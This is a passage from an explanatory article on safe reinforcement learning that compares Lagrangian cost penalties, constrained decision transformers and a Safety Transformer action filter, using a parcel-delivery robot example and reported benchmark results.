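# Separating safety modelling from reward learning in safe reinforcement learning

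## What safe reinforcement learning optimises, and what can be separated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that later actions earn more. Researchers have applied it to board games, robots, energy management and the tuning of large language models. Outside a simulator, some errors injure people or wreck equipment. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to earn reward while keeping harm within stated limits, both in use and, ideally, during learning.

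In safe reinforcement learning, a single learner can weigh reward and harm together, or one component can learn what safe behaviour looks like from its own data while another learns to maximise reward. Many methods fall between these two designs, and describing where they fall requires specific terms.

### Reward, cost and a budget

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office floor with an open staircase in the middle. Its *state* at each moment is its position, speed and distance from the top step. In each state it takes an *action*, such as turning or speeding up. The *policy*, usually a neural network in current systems, gives the probability of each action in each state. One working shift is an *episode*, and the sequence of states and actions over the shift is a *trajectory*. If each delivered parcel earns a reward of 1, the total for the shift is the *return*.

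The standard formal model of these terms is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering* (Fiorino, 2026) lists its parts: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, the reward function, the distribution of starting states, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

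The return is silent about the stairs, so the designer adds a second number, the *cost*. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 each time a wheel comes within 20 centimetres of the top step. An MDP with such costs, and limits on them, is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. Write R(τ) for the total reward of a trajectory τ and C(τ) for its total cost. The problem is then:

maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ d

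E stands for the average over many episodes under the same policy, and d is the *cost budget*.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that safety should be specified separately from the reward because task and safety are different kinds of specification. Safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost further makes the system no safer in any way that matters, and a cost budget expresses that directly. They also conjecture that a learned cost function will transfer between tasks better than a learned reward function, because a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. They address the criticism that somebody still has to specify the cost, and that a mistake there produces an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward does. For example, a cost that counts wheels near the top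 step does not penalise dropping parcels down the stairwell. They reply that people can teach a cost function by example, as they already do with rewards.

### Fixed penalties and the Lagrangian method

The simplest way to handle cost is to subtract a fixed penalty per unit of cost from the reward. In an invented example, the robot delivers 20 parcels a shift at a cost of 12 on the short route past the stairs, and 14 parcels at no cost on a detour. The cost budget is 2 per shift. With a penalty of λ, the short route scores 20 − 12λ and the detour scores 14, so the two tie at λ = 0.5. The robot therefore always takes the short route at a penalty of 0.4, which exceeds the budget, and always takes the detour at 0.6, which leaves the budget unused.

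Neither is what the designer wanted. Taking the short route in one shift out of six gives an average of 15 parcels and a cost of exactly 2, which is the best these two routes allow. No value of λ makes that policy score higher than every other; at 0.5, every mixture of the two routes scores 14. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a formal example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* where no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the optimal policy. They address this by making the changing weights part of the state.

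In practice the designer does not know the break-even point either, and the range of penalties that work can be narrow. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports an experiment on Ant-Circle, in which a simulated legged robot earns reward for running in a circle. A penalty of 1 produced policies with very high costs, while a penalty of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. The right size also changes from task to task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments to find the largest value up to which the average return stayed above three quarters of the unpenalised figure. That value was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. The right size can also change within a single training run. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) points out that returns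 grow as a policy improves, so a penalty large enough for the end of training may outweigh the reward at the start and leave the policy stuck avoiding all risk.

The usual answer is to let the penalty move. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. Instead of choosing the fine, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. In the CMDP the fine is a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, and the policy trains to maximise

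E[R(τ)] − λ(E[C(τ)] − d)

After each round of training the algorithm measures the average cost and sets

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while cost exceeds the budget, falls when cost is below it, and never drops under zero. With η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the robot's first rounds might go as follows.

| Round | λ during the round | Measured cost per shift | Calculation | New λ |
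| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 0 + 0.1 × (12 − 2) | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 7 | 1.0 + 0.1 × (7 − 2) | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 2) | 1.4 |

The robot exceeded its budget in rounds 1 and 2, and it had to, because only excess cost raises the multiplier λ. λ kept rising in round 2 even though the cost was already falling, and by round 3 it was three times the break-even value. If the robot now takes only the detour, at a cost of 0, λ falls by 0.2 each round. After five more rounds λ reaches 0.4, the short route scores higher again, and the robot goes back to the stairs.

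Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found this pattern in real training runs, with the cost and the multiplier oscillating a quarter of a cycle apart. They traced it to the update rule, which only accumulates past excess. Existing convergence proofs give little assurance of safety during training because they assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so many unsafe policies can occur before the penalty takes full effect. Their rule also responds to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing, and it damped the oscillations.

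Damping helps, but it does not guarantee that the policy stays within the budget. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared the simple rule, Stooke's rule and the best fixed multiplier they could find on eight simulated tasks, with ten runs each. No method was best on every task. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, all three exceeded it on average, two of them by about half a point and Stooke's rule by almost six. Even when a method met a limit on average, individual runs could exceed it. The multiplier rules also still need some hand-tuning. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation of the widely used code library OmniSafe, too large a starting multiplier or step size can lower the reward, and too small a one can lead to violations.

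In their benchmark, Ray and colleagues ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without a Lagrange multiplier across 18 simulated environments. By the end of training, the constrained version had only 2.6% of the plain version's cost in excess of the limit, but it also earned only 24% of the plain version's return. Over the whole of training, its cost rate was about a quarter of the plain version's, though that measure includes cost within the limit.

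### Three safety requirements

The robot that takes the short route one shift in six meets its budget of 2 on average, but it incurs a cost of 12 on that shift. Whether that is acceptable depends on which requirement the designer intended.

A *budget on average*, E[C(τ)] ≤ d, is the ordinary CMDP requirement. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute its popularity partly to the fact that averages add. The expected value of "reward minus λ times cost" is the expected reward minus λ times the expected cost, so the Lagrangian method can use any ordinary algorithm to optimise the combined number.

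A *budget in every episode* requires that C(τ) ≤ d with probability 1. The robot could meet it by using the short route for a sixth of each shift, which would bring in the same 15 parcels. To do so, it must track how much of the budget is left, which its position and speed do not show. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) therefore adds the remaining budget as a quantity to track. It also argues that standard methods for average budgets satisfy them only in the long run, possibly after an unbounded number of violations.

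Requiring *no failure ever* is stricter still. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of failure states, which for the robot would be lying at the foot of the stairs, and requires that the probability of ever entering one is zero. A positive average budget cannot express this. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.001 per shift, a fleet of a thousand robots can average one fall per shift and stay within budget. The robot must also avoid states from which failure is inevitable. If it is rolling towards the top step too fast to brake, it has not failed yet, but it has already left the *safe set*, the states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever.

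### Learning from records

So far the robot has learned *online*, by acting and training on what happened. In *offline* learning, the designer has only a fixed dataset of trajectories, such as logs of people steering the robot by remote control. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the recorded actions, here the human operators.

Offline training endangers nobody, because the learner works from logged data and takes no actions. It therefore cannot try an action to see what follows, and the finished policy may reach situations that the logs do not cover, a mismatch called *distribution shift*. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a further problem for Lagrangian methods in this setting. These methods compare estimated cost with a fixed limit, so a slight underestimate can let an unsafe policy through, whereas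 overestimating every policy's return by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged.

One offline approach treats control as sequence prediction instead of estimating future reward. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, which predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) represents each recorded trajectory as a repeating triple of return-to-go, state and action. The *return-to-go* is the reward still to come from the present step to the end of the episode, so for a shift that delivered 18 parcels it starts at 18 and drops to 17 after the first delivery. In training, the network sees a stretch of recent steps and learns to predict each recorded action from what came earlier. In use, the operator sets a desired return, the network outputs an action, the robot carries it out,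 and the program reduces the requested return by the reward received. The network imitates trajectories that went on to earn the requested return. In a small demonstration, a model trained only on random walks through a graph produced shortest paths when given the highest return as its target. The design does not model cost. In the parcel robot's logs, the shifts with 20 deliveries are the ones spent beside the stairs, so requesting a return of 20 leads the network to imitate those shifts.

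### Five things that can be kept apart

A method can separate safety from reward at several points in a system, and it may separate them at one point and combine them at the next.

The weakest form of separation is in the signal, where the environment or a human labeller records cost separately from reward. The constrained decision transformer goes little further, because although it takes a target return and a target cost as separate inputs, a single model learns to act on both.

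The *value estimates* can be separate too. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier λ learns one estimate of future reward and another of future cost. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the algorithm then scores each action by its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage. An action's advantage is how much more reward or cost it is expected to bring than the policy's average from that state. The score trains a single policy, which therefore combines reward and cost.

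A designer can also split the *model or policy*. Some systems train a *task policy* to earn reward and a separate backup policy solely to keep or restore safety. The two policies may still learn at the same time and from the same experience.

Training the safety model on separate data and in a separate phase removes that link. Fiorino's Safety Transformer learns from expert trajectories, all of them safe, before the task policy takes its first step. It then limits the actions the policy can choose.

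The last thing that can be separated is the *component that acts at run time*. In Oh and colleagues' design, a safety filter between the task policy and the motors passes safe actions through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. The task policy does not need to contain any information about the filter.

From here on, *safety model* means any learned component trained only on information about safety. A method is *decoupled* where different components learn safety and reward, and *coupled* where the same component learns both. Methods can be partly decoupled, so it is necessary to say at which level each term applies. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, fits one model to judgements of helpfulness and another to judgements of harm, then trains a single policy using both, so it is decoupled in its models but coupled in its policy. The separation can also be one-way. The Safety Transformer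 is trained without rewards, but the task policy learns entirely from experience that the Safety Transformer has already filtered.

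## Constrained decision transformers: one model conditioned on reward and cost

The constrained decision transformer (CDT) learns about both reward and cost in a single network, and the operator sets a target for each at deployment. Liu and colleagues built it in 2023 by adding the cost-to-go to the decision transformer's input. They also trained the network to output a range of actions instead of one, and added relabelled copies of trajectories to the dataset.

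### How the model learns and acts

For each step of a logged trajectory, the network takes as input the return-to-go, the cost-to-go (the cost still to come in the episode), the state and the action, in that order. It predicts each action from the ten most recent steps.

The original decision transformer outputs a single action. CDT outputs a bell curve over actions, with a mean and a spread for quantities such as steering angle and speed, and the program draws the action from that curve. Training minimises the average over the dataset of

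−log π(a | o) − λH[π(· | o)]

Here o is the recent sequence of targets, states and actions, a is the recorded action, and π is the probability density that the network assigns to it. H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the density is, and λ is a fixed weight unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. The first term makes the recorded action likely. The second favours a wider spread, which discourages the network from fitting the logs too closely. Neither term maximises reward or limits cost. The network learns which actions preceded given levels of reward and cost, and the budget only helps describe the trajectory to imitate.

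Liu and colleagues give a toy example of why the spread might help safety. Three actions earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The first two have zero cost. The third has a cost of 10 but never appears in the logs, so a model that extrapolates from the other two may wrongly predict that it is safe and the best choice. A policy with a single output then always picks the third action, at an expected cost of 10. A policy that picks actions in proportion to their reward chooses it half the time, at an expected cost of 5. This halves the expected cost of the model's mistake but does not prevent the mistake.

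The altered labels deal with requests that no logged trajectory fulfilled. Suppose the parcel robot's best shift within a cost of 2 delivered 15 parcels at a cost of 1, and the operator requests 19 parcels at a cost of 2. The network has no example of that combination, so it is hard to know in advance which target it will miss. Liu and colleagues manufacture examples. The program draws a random cost κ from the range in the logs, and a random reward ρ above the best logged reward at that cost. It finds the highest-earning trajectory τ* whose cost is at most κ, copies its states and actions, and shifts the labels at every step:

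new return-to-go = old return-to-go + ρ − R(τ*)

new cost-to-go = old cost-to-go + κ − C(τ*)

For the request of 19 parcels at a cost of 2, each return label in the copied shift rises by 4 and each cost label by 1. This trains the network to respond to an impossible request with the actions that earned 15 parcels within the budget. The relabelling is the only step in which CDT ranks cost above reward, and it does so through examples instead of a rule. It also assumes that the copied shift's low cost came from skill rather than luck.

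In use, the program subtracts the reward and cost of each step from their respective targets. Suppose the operator requests 15 parcels at a cost of 2.

| Step | Return-to-go | Cost-to-go | Action | Reward received | Cost received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 2 | Cut past the stairs | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | Hand over a parcel | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 1 | Cut past the stairs | 0 | 1 |

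The robot starts step 4 with a return-to-go of 14 and a cost-to-go of 0, which matches the start of a logged shift on the detour, so the network should now keep away from the stairs. But the program draws the action at random from a curve, so a wheel may still come too close again, and the cost-to-go would then become −1. No training example has a negative cost-to-go, because costs are never negative and the relabelling never lowers a label below zero. The network still outputs an action, and CDT, unlike the Safety Transformer, has no component that can block it.

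The subtraction also requires the robot to receive its reward and cost immediately after each step, in use as well as in training. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of CDT. If the office confirmed deliveries only in the evening, the return-to-go would be wrong until then.

### Why condition on cost instead of penalising it?

Liu and colleagues argue for CDT partly because offline Lagrangian methods struggle when they update the multiplier with biased cost estimates. The estimates tend to be biased because the logs come from various unknown behaviour policies, not from the policy in training. Suppose the update rule from the previous section has a step size of 0.1 and a budget of 2. If the policy's true cost is 3 but the estimate is 1.5, the multiplier falls by 0.05 every round until it reaches zero, and the penalty disappears while the policy is still over budget. If the true cost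 is 1 but the estimate is 2.5, the multiplier keeps rising, and the policy gives up reward to reduce a cost that was already acceptable.

CDT needs no such estimate, because its cost labels are sums of recorded costs. It also lets the operator tighten the budget by entering a smaller number, without training a new policy. Lagrangian training needs a fixed budget, because changing it midway can destabilise the multiplier, so a robot trained this way needs a new policy when it moves from an empty warehouse to a hospital with a stricter limit.

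Both points are good, but they concern the labels. A correct label gives the cost of a logged trajectory. The new policy may have a different cost under distribution shift, and CDT contains no estimate that would reveal the difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no rigorous safety guarantee.

### ε-reducibility: when the data tempt the learner

Some datasets hardly need a safety method at all. If the shifts that earned most were also the safe ones, a learner that ignores cost will copy safe behaviour. Liu and colleagues measure this with two quantities. For a budget κ, let PF be the highest reward among trajectories with a cost of at most κ, and IPF the highest reward among trajectories with a cost of at least κ. The dataset is *ε-reducible* at that budget, with

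ε = PF − IPF

The name refers to reducing the safe problem to an ordinary offline one. Suppose the parcel robot's logs hold five shifts.

| Shift | Cost | Parcels delivered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 14 |
| B | 1 | 15 |
| C | 6 | 17 |
| D | 9 | 11 |
| E | 12 | 20 |

With a budget of 2, PF is 15 (shift B) and IPF is 20 (shift E), so ε is −5. A learner that maximizes reward will imitate E. Deleting C and E lowers IPF to 11 and raises ε to 4, and the most rewarding remaining shift is then a safe one. ε depends on both the dataset and the budget. For example, with all five shifts and a budget of 10, PF is 17 and ε is −3.

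They conjecture that a smaller ε makes the problem harder. To test this, they took data for two simulated robots, a legged "ant" and a drone, that earn reward for running fast between two boundaries. They removed the trajectories that broke the budget and earned more than those exactly on it. That raised ε, as a fraction of the best return, from −0.040 to 0.189 for the ant and from −0.281 to 0.102 for the drone. They then trained three offline learners that don't use cost: the plain decision transformer, and BCQ and BEAR, which estimate future reward while keeping the policy close to the logged actions. In the scores below, a reward of 0 is the worst return in the dataset and 100 is the best. Cost is a multiple of the budget, so anything above 1 breaks it.

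| Learner | Full data: reward | Full data: cost | Reduced data: reward | Reduced data: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision transformer | 72.6 | 3.58 | 72.6 | 0.97 |
| BCQ | 79.0 | 4.20 | 62.5 | 0.85 |
| BEAR | 66.6 | 1.08 | 58.7 | 0.28 |

These averages over the two robots hide two small violations on the reduced data, 1.03 for the decision transformer on the drone and 1.19 for BCQ on the ant. Still, the drop in cost is large, and it is probably the paper's most interesting result on the wider question of separation. Learners with no cost input came close to safe behaviour because somebody had already used the cost labels to choose their data.

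Liu and colleagues compare values of ε only within one task, and warn that noisy logs can distort them. Using ε also means assuming that the learner cannot do much better than its data. A learner that could combine parts of different shifts might find a lucrative but dangerous route that nobody had logged, and a positive ε would not indicate that it exists.

### The 2023 experiments

The main experiments used five simulated tasks. In three, a car, a drone or an ant ran between boundaries, with a cost for crossing them or speeding. In the other two, the car or the drone circled a point, with a cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. The cost budget was 10 per episode. Each score below is the mean over 20 episodes from each of three training runs, then over tasks.

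The comparison methods included BCQ and BEAR with Lagrange multipliers, and two methods designed for offline safe learning, CPQ and COptiDICE. DT-Cost is a decision transformer with a cost-to-go input and none of CDT's training changes. BC-Safe imitates only trajectories that stayed within the budget.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks with cost below 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
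| BC-Safe | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |
| DT-Cost | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
| BCQ with multiplier | 79.5 | 2.67 | 0 of 5 |
| BEAR with multiplier | 59.4 | 1.20 | 2 of 5 |
| CPQ | 75.9 | 2.84 | 3 of 5 |
| COptiDICE | 50.7 | 2.96 | 2 of 5 |
| CDT without relabelled data | 85.0 | 1.54 | 0 of 5 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 82.5 | 0.74 | 4 of 5 |
| CDT with a single output action | 86.0 | 4.55 | 0 of 5 |

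DT-Cost gives a sequence model the cost budget as an input, but this did almost nothing to keep the model within the budget. On the car's running task, it earned slightly more reward than the best trajectory in the dataset and incurred almost twelve times the permitted cost. The relabelled data and the spread of actions were both necessary, whereas the entropy term made little difference.

BC-Safe is simpler than CDT and was safer on average. It earned 12 points less reward than CDT, mostly because of the drone's running task, where it scored 32.7 against CDT's 63.6. CDT has an advantage here because it can learn from trajectories that exceeded the budget without copying their cost.

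Liu and colleagues also held the reward target fixed and varied the cost target. CDT's actual cost followed the target and stayed below it, and its behaviour levelled off once the target passed the highest cost in the data. An imitation policy that received the cost target as an extra input worked for targets within the range of the data. Beyond that range, its cost rose sharply on the car's running task and its reward fell on the other tasks. When they instead fixed the cost target and raised the reward target, the version of CDT without relabelled data exceeded the cost target, while full CDT's reward levelled off and its cost stayed within the target.

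These costs are averages, so they don't show that CDT stayed within budget in every episode. The data also suited the method unusually well. The team generated the logs with Stooke's multiplier rule while gradually loosening the budget, then thinned them to cover the range of costs and rewards evenly. CDT therefore had examples near almost any pair of targets an operator might request, whereas logs from a real office would probably cluster around a few habits.

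### When the two targets conflict

CDT did much worse in later tests on harder tasks. Xue, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer* (2025), tested it with four reward targets and four cost targets on a task in which a simple robot must press the right button among hazards. Changing the reward target greatly changed both the reward and the cost, but changing the cost target hardly affected the cost. When the two targets conflicted, the network followed the reward target.

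The characteristic weakness of coupling reward and cost in this way is that the training loss treats both as values to match, even though cost only has to stay within a budget and reward should be as high as possible. If no behaviour matches both values, the network has to miss at least one, and nothing in the loss determines which.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when the targets can be trusted. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, CDT's policy for a target pair F becomes

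π(a | s) = β(a | s) × P(F | s, a) / P(F | s)

where β is the behaviour policy, and P(F | s, a) is the chance that β goes on to achieve exactly that reward and cost after taking action a in state s. CDT thus takes the logged behaviour and makes each action more or less likely according to how often it led to the requested pair.

Their theorem concerns the gap between what the operator requests and what the policy delivers on average. Let α be the smallest chance, over starting states, that the behaviour policy achieves the requested pair. Let δ be the chance that a single step departs from what a deterministic rule would predict, and H the number of steps. The requested return then exceeds the expected return by at most a constant times

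δ × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a perfectly predictable world δ is zero and the gap disappears, provided the logs contain the pair at all. When δ is above zero, coverage matters a great deal. The bracket equals 4 if half of the logged trajectories achieve the pair, but 102 if only one in a hundred does. Operators want high reward at low cost, which is often the rarest combination in the logs.

The theorem gives the same bound for cost, but as published it limits how far the expected cost can fall *below* the target, while safety requires a limit on how far the cost can exceed it. The proof looks symmetric enough to provide that limit too, though the theorem does not include it.

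### Deriving the reward target from the budget

One way to avoid an unattainable reward target is to predict the target instead of asking the operator for it. Xue and colleagues' method, CoPDT, uses the same logs to train a second network that predicts the return-to-go from the state and the cost-to-go. At each step, it samples many candidate returns from this network and uses one near the top as the reward target, choosing a lower one as the remaining budget shrinks. A robot with a cost-to-go of 0 therefore receives a target typical of logged shifts that incurred no further cost, rather than the remainder of a high target set at the start of the day.

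The comparison covered 26 tasks, each with budgets of 10, 20, 40 and 80. CoPDT's average cost was below the budget on 15 tasks and equal to it on one more, against 7 for CDT. Across all tasks, CoPDT's average cost was 1.11 times the budget, against 2.19 for CDT. Its average reward was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.56, on a scale where 1 is the best return in the data.

The repair made the policies much safer, but it was incomplete and sacrificed reward. On the button task, cost fell from 5.16 to 0.66 while reward fell from 0.54 to 0.05, so the robot had more or less stopped doing the task. CDT earned more reward there but incurred five times the permitted cost, so the logs may contain very little behaviour that is both safe and useful. The operator can tune how far down the list CoPDT picks near the end of the budget, but choosing that setting well requires some knowledge of the policy's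 true cost, which an offline dataset does not supply.

CoPDT can also use one policy for tasks with different cost functions, such as different speed limits. It identifies the task from an expert trajectory, using one encoder for the steps that incurred a cost and another for the steps that did not. When a single policy covered all 26 tasks and all four budgets, CoPDT's average cost was 1.45 times the budget, compared with 4.38 times for a version of CDT that received short pieces of expert trajectories. CoPDT's reward was again lower, at 0.38 against 0.58.

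### Bringing value estimates back

CDT inherits another weakness from the decision transformer. It lacks *stitching*, the ability to combine the good parts of different trajectories, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as the central limitation of decision transformers. Suppose one logged shift delivered 9 parcels in the morning and 4 in the afternoon, another delivered 5 and then 8, and both robots stood in the same spot at noon. A robot that copied the better half of each shift would deliver 17, but both shifts are labelled 13, and the data contains no trajectory labelled 17. Methods that estimate future reward can stitch, because they pass the value of the good afternoon back to every morning that leads to it.

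*Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) gets that ability from an ordinary value-estimating method, which it trains first. It then replaces return-to-go labels in the data with the learned values. The value at noon is 8, so the label at the start of the productive morning becomes 9 + 8 = 17, which gives the transformer an example to imitate.

Cost complicates stitching because it adds up. If each good half used 2 units of cost, the stitched shift uses 4, which exceeds a budget of 2 even though each half alone would have met it. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints*, adapted the relabelling to account for the trade-off between safety and reward. They report that their method, the constrained Q-learning decision transformer, outperformed several baselines across a range of offline safe benchmarks. Its drawback is that the training labels again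 depend on learned estimates, which CDT did not need.

Bai and colleagues went further in the same direction. Their method, RCDT, keeps both of CDT's targets and adds three things to the training. It gives each trajectory a weight

W = exp(aR) × sigmoid(g(c − C))

where R and C are the trajectory's total reward and cost, c is a reference cost, and a and g are settings. The sigmoid is a smooth switch that falls from 1 towards 0 as the cost passes c, so profitable trajectories within the limit dominate the imitation. RCDT also trains one network to estimate future reward and another to estimate future cost. The loss favours actions with high estimated reward and penalises actions with high estimated cost, through a coefficient that rises and falls like a Lagrange multiplier.

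This brings back much of what Liu and colleagues had argued against, including a learned cost estimate that the algorithm compares with a fixed number. Here, however, the number only sets the strength of the penalty during training, and the operator still chooses the budget afterwards through the cost-to-go.

It worked rather well. Bai and colleagues tested one trained policy per dataset at three budgets, on 34 tasks from three simulators.

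| Simulator | CDT: reward | CDT: cost | RCDT: reward | RCDT: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafetyGym (navigation and locomotion) | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| BulletSafetyGym (running and circling) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

CDT exceeded the budget on 11 of the 34 tasks and RCDT on 5, by substantial margins. On one task in which a car follows a circular route, RCDT's cost was 2.14 times the budget, compared with 1.78 times for CDT.

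CDT looks considerably safer in this table than in Xue and colleagues' tests, but the tasks and budgets differ. Xue and colleagues included a budget of 10 on every task, whereas the strictest SafetyGym budget here was 20. The score divides cost by budget, so an episode with a cost of 20 scores 2 under a budget of 10 but only 0.25 under a budget of 80. Strict budgets therefore affect the average most, and a method that responds weakly to its cost target does worst under them.

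Removing parts of RCDT showed what each contributed. On a task where a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed limit, CDT scored 0.61 for reward with a cost of 0.22. Adding the trajectory weights and the reward estimate raised reward to 0.80 and cost to 0.54. Adding the cost penalty as well kept reward at 0.80 and lowered cost to 0.45. Most of the gain in reward therefore came from using cost budget that CDT had left unused, and the penalty limited the increase in cost.

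The team also deliberately degraded the data. When they kept only the best and worst fifths of the hopping trajectories, CDT's reward dropped to 0.24 at a cost of 1.50, while RCDT's was 0.66 at a cost of 0.86. But CDT did better on a swimming task with the top 40% of trajectories removed. Its reward was 0.63 and RCDT's was 0.43, and both models stayed within the cost budget.

### More than one constraint

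A cost-to-go is a running total, but some rules, such as "stop at the sign, wait, then go if the junction is clear", depend on the order of events and cannot be written as a sum. Guo, Zhou and Li (2024), in *Temporal Logic Specification-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the cost-to-go with scores from signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. For the rule "always stay below 2 metres per second", the score is the smallest margin over the period, so a robot that peaks at 1.7 scores 0.3 and one that peaks at 2.5 scores −0.5. The network receives one score for the trajectory so far and a target score for the rest. Because the score is a minimum and not a sum, the program cannot lower the target by subtraction, and the operator must fix the target for every step in advance.

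Other systems have several ordinary costs, such as collisions, driving too fast and driving too slowly, each with its own budget. CDT can take one cost-to-go per constraint, but each extra input lengthens the sequence, and a transformer's computation grows with the square of the length. The conflict between targets also gets worse, because a reward attainable within the collision budget may be unattainable within the speed budget.

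*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) splits the prediction of the reward target by constraint. For each constraint, a separate small network, called an expert, predicts a bell curve of attainable returns from that constraint's cost-to-go alone. Another network, the router, assigns each expert a weight, and the program multiplies the weighted curves into a single curve and draws the target from it. Mamba, a sequence model whose computation grows linearly with sequence length, then outputs the action. The team trains the action network first, then the experts, then the router, freezing each stage before starting the next.

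The multiplication favours confident experts. Suppose the collision expert predicts 16 parcels with a variance of 1, the speed expert predicts 12 with a variance of 4, and the router weights them equally. The centre of the combined curve is

(0.5 × 16/1 + 0.5 × 12/4) / (0.5/1 + 0.5/4) = 9.5 / 0.625 = 15.2

That is well above 12 parcels, the typical number under the speed expert. The combination is a kind of average, but satisfying every budget requires something closer to a minimum, so much depends on the router learning to favour the tightest constraint.

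In experiments on ten tasks with two or three constraints each, CORMA kept its worst cost within budget on every task. Versions of CDT and CoPDT extended to several constraints did so on one task each. CORMA took 0.005 seconds to choose an action, compared with 0.008 for CDT. Its costs also stayed within budget for combinations of budgets absent from the training data, though Ni and colleagues plot that test for only one task, a circling drone.

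Tests of CORMA variants show where its improvement came from. The method met every budget on six of the ten tasks when a transformer replaced Mamba, on four when it had no experts, and on none when one network predicted the reward target from all the costs together. The last result supports learning about different constraints separately. It does not show that safety and reward should be separate, because each of CORMA's experts learns to predict reward from cost.

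## The Safety Transformer: a filter trained only on safe trajectories

Fiorino developed the Safety Transformer, a filter, in a doctoral dissertation at the Politecnico di Torino. It learns from safe trajectories without reward or cost labels, and it predicts neither reward nor cost. Its only information about safety comes from the choice of which trajectories to include in the training data.

The Safety Transformer responds to problems with two established approaches. A Lagrangian learner has to exceed its budget before the multiplier rises, as the parcel robot did, so it can be trained safely only in a simulator. An accurate simulator of a complicated setting is hard to build. The other approach, *shielding*, checks each action against a formal rule. For a water tank, the rule might require that the level stay between empty and full, and that the valve hold its position for three seconds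 after every switch. To predict which actions would break the rule, the shield needs a model of how the tank fills, and someone has to get both the model and the rule right. Fiorino proposes the Safety Transformer for settings where nobody can write these down but people or programs can act safely and leave records.

### How the filter works

At each step, the program passes the history of states to the Safety Transformer, which outputs a probability for every available action. The program removes the actions whose probability falls below a threshold, τ. The learning algorithm then picks one of the remaining actions according to its own policy, and the environment returns a new state, which the program adds to the history. This method works with any learning algorithm that can choose from a restricted list of actions. The list of actions must be finite, and the states must be discrete or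 rounded to discrete values.

The filter uses the whole history because the current state may not show the danger. The first experiment uses a small grid where one trap moves on a fixed schedule and the state gives only the learner's position. The filter can infer the trap's position from the number of steps taken so far. Fiorino illustrates the filter's output with three situations on that grid, with a threshold of 0.15.

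| Situation | North | East | South | West | Pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trap nearby | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| North leads into a trap | 0.009 | 0.248 | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| South and west may lead into a trap | 0.329 | 0.325 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.328 |

The probabilities add up to 1, so when k actions are safe, a well-trained model gives each of them about 1/k. With five actions, a safe one should get at least 0.2. A threshold of 0.15 leaves some room for error if the data favour some safe actions over others, while a threshold of 0.05 would make an unsafe action more likely to get through. The probabilities reflect how typical each action is of the safe recordings, so they do not estimate the chance of harm.

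This arithmetic also means that the filter can never block every action. Five probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be below 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 always lets at least one action through. The same holds for the second experiment, with 15 actions and a threshold of 0.05. Both training programs end the episode if the filter blocks every action. Fiorino reports that this never happened and suggests that the environments' dynamics may be part of the reason, but the thresholds alone guarantee it. Even if the parcel robot were already rolling towards the top step too fast to brake, the filter would still let some action through.

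### A grid with a moving trap

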